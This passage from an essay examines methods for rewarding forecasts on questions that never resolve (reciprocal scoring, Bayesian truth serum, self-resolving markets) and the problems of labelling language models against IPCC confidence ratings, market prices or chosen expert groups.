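This argument depends on the all-or-nothing prize. The researchers recommend a graded prize instead, based on the distance from the other team's median. If Anna says 500 million and her eleven teammates say 0, the median is still 0, so the lazy equilibrium survives. Karger and colleagues expect the graded prize to encourage effort in practice, and they also rely on forecasters caring about their reputations. The Astral Codex Ten post *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the danger of admitting weak forecasters.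 Strong forecasters would predict the weak ones' poor answer, and everyone would converge on it.

Forecasters may also leave out something they know if they expect the other team to have missed it. The proposed remedy is large teams. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a given article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But people recruited from the same forecasting contests may have the same gaps in knowledge, so their chances may not be independent. For example, if nobody on the other team reads Hungarian, a forecaster who finds a revealing document about 1914 in a Budapest archive earns more by ignoring it.

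### Two tests of reciprocal scoring

Karger and colleagues first tried the incentive on questions that would soon resolve. In June 2021, 1,284 online participants forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, such as the price of oil and the number of new COVID-19 cases in India. For each quantity they gave five numbers, from a low one that they thought the true value had a 5% chance of falling below to a high one with a 95% chance.

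The researchers randomly divided the participants into three groups. One group competed for $100 prizes by trying to be accurate, and another by trying to match a panel of 17 superforecasters. The third entered a lottery for the same prizes. The table shows each group's median error, measured in standard deviations from the lottery group's average. Lower numbers are better.

| | Lottery | Paid for accuracy | Paid for matching the panel | Superforecasters |
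|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle estimate only | −0.34 | −0.53 | −0.52 | −0.87 |
| All five numbers | −0.32 | −0.61 | −0.51 | −0.82 |

On the middle estimate, people paid for matching the panel did as well as people paid for accuracy (p = 0.40), and both did better than the lottery group. On all five numbers, those paid for matching did slightly worse than those paid for accuracy (p = 0.03).

Neither row measures calibration, which would require counting how often the true value fell below each number. The second row uses the squared distance of all five numbers from the true value, so a forecaster expects the best score if she puts them all close to her average estimate, and reporting her uncertainty honestly makes her expected score worse. The typical range from the group paid for accuracy was narrower on eight of the ten questions and equally wide on the other two, which may explain the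 group's advantage.

The test also had only one panel, whose members weren't trying to predict the participants. It shows that ordinary people do about as well when predicting good forecasters as when predicting events. The researchers had also told participants that the best way to match superforecasters was to be accurate. That was sensible advice for questions about oil prices, because superforecasters had earned their reputation on questions that resolved quickly. Using such a panel for questions about 1914 assumes that its skill transfers to questions that never resolve.

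In the second study, two teams did predict each other's forecasts. In August 2020, the teams' 22 proven forecasters estimated US deaths from COVID-19 that year and how 13 policies would change that number. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. Their combined forecasts implied that a package of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order would prevent more than 40,000 deaths in 2020, and that a $20 billion prize for a vaccine would prevent almost none.

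Nobody can check those effects directly, but the teams also forecast how many people would die without any sudden change of policy, and those forecasts resolved. Their median for 2020 was about 280,000 deaths, and the US reported just under 379,000. For 2021, they gave a median of about 110,000 and a 95% chance of fewer than 300,000. The country had passed 300,000 by the end of September. One epidemic isn't enough to establish that the forecasters were badly calibrated, especially since the errors in the two years probably had related causes. But the teams' agreement on policies didn't guarantee that they understood how deadly the epidemic would be.

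Karger and colleagues also compared the rankings with later research. The forecasters had ranked contact tracing and a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people among the least effective policies, and some later studies agreed. They had ranked a stay-at-home order as the best single policy. Several studies found weaker evidence for such orders, though the one in the forecasting question was unusually strict. Even a perfect match might not mean much because, as the Astral Codex Ten post points out, forecasters could match the literature simply by finding the best paper and copying its results.

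Of 19 forecasters who answered a survey afterwards, 7 said they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief. They estimated that the difference averaged only 15%. Seven respondents also said they had treated their own team's median as a good guide to the other team's, even if it was inaccurate.

### When both teams read the same book

Karger and colleagues suggest applying the method to claims about how history would have gone if policymakers had chosen differently, which could include the Sarajevo question. For this to work, the assumptions of their mathematical model would have to hold. In the model, each forecaster receives a signal equal to the true value plus her own error. The errors average zero, so they tend to cancel when the organisers combine many forecasts.

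Suppose the forecasters also share an error b, because they all trust the same book. If their own errors are independent with variance v, the expected squared error of an average of n forecasts is

b² + v/n.

Adding forecasters reduces only the second term. Suppose two teams of 25 estimate the population of ancient Rome using the same book, whose figure is 400,000 too high, and each person's own error typically adds or subtracts another 200,000. The teams' averages will typically be within about 57,000 of each other, which will look like close agreement, but both will be about 400,000 too high.

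The scoring rule gives nobody a reason to correct this. A forecaster who discovers that the book is wrong should still predict the book's figure if she thinks the other team believes it. The model allows that some forecasters may care about the truth for its own sake, but the organisers can't reward them for doing so.

### Surprisingly common answers

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data*, wanted to reward people for honest answers about matters only they can know, such as their tastes. Each person gives an answer and predicts how many others will give each answer. An answer's score is

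ln(actual share / predicted share),

where the predicted share is an average of everyone's predictions. People also earn something for predicting the shares well.

The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about others' opinions. Suppose people who prefer red wine expect 60% of everyone to prefer it, and people who prefer white wine expect only 40% to prefer red. A red-wine drinker then expects the average prediction for red to be 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 40% = 52%. Since she thinks the actual share is 60%, she expects "red" to be more common than predicted, and so expects the honest answer to score better. White-wine drinkers reason the same way about white. *Collective Revelation* explains that such results assume chance determines each person's preference independently and everyone knows the odds.

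Paying people according to their Bayesian truth serum scores can make them more honest. In *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, researchers asked people which brand names and scientific terms they recognised, a third of which didn't exist. The scores heavily penalised people who claimed to recognise the made-up items, and people paid by score answered more truthfully. But people already know whether they recognise a name, whereas their honest answers about Sarajevo could still be wrong.

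*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) describes a related method that does aim at the truth. The method chooses the answer that is more popular than people predicted. One question in the paper was whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Suppose 60% of people say yes, but the average prediction is that 75% will. "No" is then surprisingly popular, at 40% when people predicted 25%, and it is correct, because the capital is Harrisburg. The method works here because people who know about Harrisburg also know that many others will get it wrong.

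*Surprising Popularity*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, notes that the method could apply to almost any topic, including the morality of abortion, because nobody needs to learn the answer later. But suppose 40% of people say it is wrong to kill an animal painlessly for food, when people had predicted that only 25% would. This might mean that those who object understand something the rest have missed, or equally that they seldom mention their views. We can check how often the surprisingly popular answer is right about Harrisburg and other known facts, but we have no similar record for contested moral questions.

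### A market that ends with a forecast

Another approach is to treat a well-informed forecast as if it were the outcome. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a market in which forecasters arrive one at a time. Each sees all earlier forecasts, adds her own evidence and gives a new probability. After each forecast, the market has a small, fixed chance of ending, so nobody knows who will be last.

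Suppose the forecast was q₀ before a forecaster arrived, she changed it to q, and the final one was r. She earns

r ln(q/q₀) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − q₀)).

If a forecaster raises the forecast from 50% to 70% and the final forecast is 80%, she earns about 0.17. If the final forecast is 40%, she loses about the same amount. Someone who repeats the previous forecast earns nothing. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee, because too little new evidence arrives after them to judge their forecasts.

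Rewarding agreement gives forecasters a reason to exaggerate. Two people who agree on 90% get a better underlying score than two who agree on 60%, so a forecaster might try to push later ones towards certainty. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that her influence on the final forecast fades as more people add independent evidence. If each later forecaster reduces the limit on her influence by a tenth, 44 of them reduce it to about 1% of its original size. With enough later forecasters, honesty is her best strategy if everyone else is honest.

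The proof assumes that the forecasters start with the same beliefs, reason perfectly and know this about each other. It also assumes that their evidence is independent once the true answer is fixed, which is unlikely to hold for historians who have all read the same telegrams. Suppose five of them start from even odds of war, and each has evidence that doubles those odds. If the evidence is independent, the final odds should be 32 to 1, or 97%. If all five are relying on the same telegram, the odds should be only 2 to 1, or 67%. If traders treat the evidence as independent, the market will end at 97%, and everyone who helped push it there will make money.

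The proposal also had no empirical test in that paper, and Srinivasan and colleagues call for one. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) distinguishes their design from an ordinary market that simply pays out at its own final price, which it describes as a bubble because nothing outside the market gives the price a value. Researchers once had to settle a market on scientific replications this way because the replications took too long. The forecasts were right 75% of the time, but this is weak evidence for the method because the traders had expected actual results to decide their payments.

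The three methods differ in what they reward and in how a shared mistake affects them.

| Method | What earns a reward | Main assumption | Effect of a shared mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal scoring | Being close to the other team's median | Careful forecasters reach the same, unbiased answer | Both teams give the same wrong answer |
| Bayesian truth serum | Giving an answer more common than predicted | Opinions vary independently, with odds everyone knows | People expect the mistake to be common, so nothing reveals it |
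| Self-resolving market | Moving the forecast towards the final one | Each person's evidence is independent given the true answer | The market counts the same evidence repeatedly |

For questions that are merely slow to resolve, a chain of markets could tie today's forecasts to the eventual outcome. The Astral Codex Ten post considers whether America's economy will be larger than China's in 2100. Traders today could bet on a market's price in five years, traders then could bet on the next market's price, and so on until the last market pays out on the actual result. This could help with sea level in 2300, but the Sarajevo question has no result on which the last market could pay out.

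### Guessing what climate experts would say

Some researchers test language models directly against experts' judgements. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) uses CLIMATEX, a collection of 8,094 statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The scientists who wrote the reports had labelled their confidence in each statement as low, medium, high or very high. The researchers asked models to guess the labels for 300 of the statements.

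Gemini 2.5 Pro guessed correctly 48.7% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing and 36.2% for three educated people who weren't climate experts. RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, was correct 53.7% of the time after training on other statements in the collection. On average, most models chose higher confidence levels than the scientists did.

Giving a model more time to reason didn't reliably help. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 41.7% right without extended reasoning, 45.0% with a little, 35.7% with a medium amount, and 41.7% with the most. Before the medium length, its overconfidence relative to the scientists also grew from 6% to 21% as the reasoning became longer.

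Web search raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score to 89.3%. Lacombe and colleagues conclude that models mainly lack access to the right evidence. But the IPCC reports are public, so a search could have found the same sentence with its label, and the researchers don't report a check that rules this out. A model can also get a fair score from wording alone. OpenAI's o3 wrote a short program that chose labels from words such as "suggest" and "unlikely", and the program got 40.7% right.

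Matching every IPCC confidence label would not show that a model was calibrated about the climate. The labels describe how much good evidence there is and how far scientists agree. They don't give the probability that a statement is true, so "high confidence" has no fixed percentage. A model that matched them all could predict how IPCC authors rate evidence, which is useful, but someone would still have to find out how often the statements they rate highly are true.

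The same applies when experts do give percentages. For a group of claims, let p be the model's average probability, e the experts' average and f the share that are true. Then

|p − f| ≤ |p − e| + |e − f|.

A test against experts measures only |p − e|, the gap between the model's average probability and the experts'. If the model averages 70%, the experts average 65% and 40% of the claims are true, the measured gap is 5 points, but the model is off by 30. Nobody can measure |e − f|, the gap between the experts' average and the fraction of claims that are true, on claims that never resolve.

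### Market prices for open questions

ForecastBench, which Karger, Bastani and colleagues introduced in 2024 to test forecasting by language models, uses stand-in labels to avoid long waits. Some of its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. If one of these was still open on the scoring date, the original scoring system used the crowd's current probability as the answer. A model that had forecast 60% received a penalty of (0.6 − 0.7)² = 0.01 if the crowd's probability was 70% on that date.

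If prices are calibrated, they have an advantage over outcomes. Suppose a model gives 70% to 100 independent claims, and each has a 70% chance of being true. The share that turn out true will typically miss 70% by almost five points through luck. The average price isn't affected by this luck, so a tester can learn more from fewer questions.

A score measured against market prices means something different from an ordinary Brier score, which is measured against outcomes. If the price is 70% and that is the right probability, a model that says 70% gets a perfect score of 0 while the question is open. Once the question resolves, the model's expected score is 0.21. Averages that mix open and resolved questions therefore depend partly on how many are still open.

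Scoring a model against market prices also penalises it for knowing better than the crowd. Suppose the right probability is 90%, the price stays at 70%, one model says 90% and another copies the price. If they are scored by squared error, where lower is better, the copier gets 0 against the price and the better forecaster gets 0.04. Against outcomes, the copier's expected score is 0.13 and the better forecaster's is 0.09. Training on prices would therefore teach a model to copy the crowd's mistakes.

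A good score on open questions therefore means that a model agrees with the crowd. That is some evidence that the model is accurate, because testers can check how well calibrated the same crowd has been on similar questions that did resolve. The evidence weakens as the resolution date gets further away. Few traders will tie up money for eighty years to correct a price, so prices on such questions may stay wrong. A market on Sarajevo could also have prices, but its traders would have no eventual outcome to bet on.

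### Who should supply the label?

On contested questions, the choice of judges can determine the answer. A model trained to match the superforecasters in the 2022 existential-risk tournament would give human extinction by 2100 a 1% chance, while one trained to match the experts would give it 6%. The moral question about animals leaves even more room for choice, since philosophers, farmers and randomly chosen citizens may all disagree.

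This raises an old dispute about whether science can avoid value judgements. Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that it can't. Evidence never proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. He thought we should demand stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective.

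A simple calculation shows how costs enter the decision. Let C be the cost of accepting a false hypothesis and D the cost of rejecting a true one. If the hypothesis has probability p, accepting it has an expected cost of (1 − p)C and rejecting it has one of pD. Accepting is better when

p > C/(C + D).

If wrongly declaring the drug safe would be 99 times worse than wrongly rejecting it, the scientist should be more than 99% sure it is safe before saying so. If the two mistakes about the buckles are equally bad, more than 50% is enough.

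Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied to Rudner that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can state probabilities and leave decisions to the people who bear the consequences. A physician and a veterinarian may need different levels of certainty that a vaccine is free of live virus, so no single verdict would suit both, but they can use the same probability. Rudner had anticipated part of this reply by arguing that a scientist who states a probability has accepted the hypothesis that this is the right probability. Jeffrey answered that someone can have a degree of belief without accepting a further claim about it.

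Training a language model on questions without answers brings back Rudner's problem, even if the model, like Jeffrey's ideal scientist, only gives calibrated probabilities and leaves decisions to the user. The developer has to accept someone's judgement as the label. If she worries more about complacency than about false alarms, she may prefer the experts' 6% for extinction, and her values will then affect a number that users take to be purely factual.

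The best reply is that she can treat the choice between the groups as another uncertain question of fact and weigh them by how reliable she thinks they are, rather than accept either one outright. If she trusts them equally, she might train the model to say 3.5%. People with very different values could agree on the weights by looking at each group's past accuracy and knowledge of the subject. This extends Jeffrey's answer from hypotheses to judges. It works fairly well for questions of fact, though a record on short-range questions may be a poor guide to the right weights for questions about extinction or Sarajevo.

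Using other people's judgements in place of the missing answer works less well for moral questions. To weigh philosophers against farmers on whether killing animals is wrong, the developer needs a view about who understands morality better, and people who disagree about animals may disagree about that too. Equal weights don't avoid the problem, because someone still has to decide which groups to include.

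She could instead have the model report each group's view separately. For disputes about China, Karger and colleagues describe a similar proposal in which forecasters predict what each of four schools of thought would say. A model could estimate, for example, that 70% of one country's adults, and 40% of another's, would call it wrong to kill an animal painlessly for food. Surveys can check these claims about opinion, and people can agree on them whatever they think about animals. But a user who wants to know whether the killing is wrong still has to decide whose opinion, if anyone's, should count.
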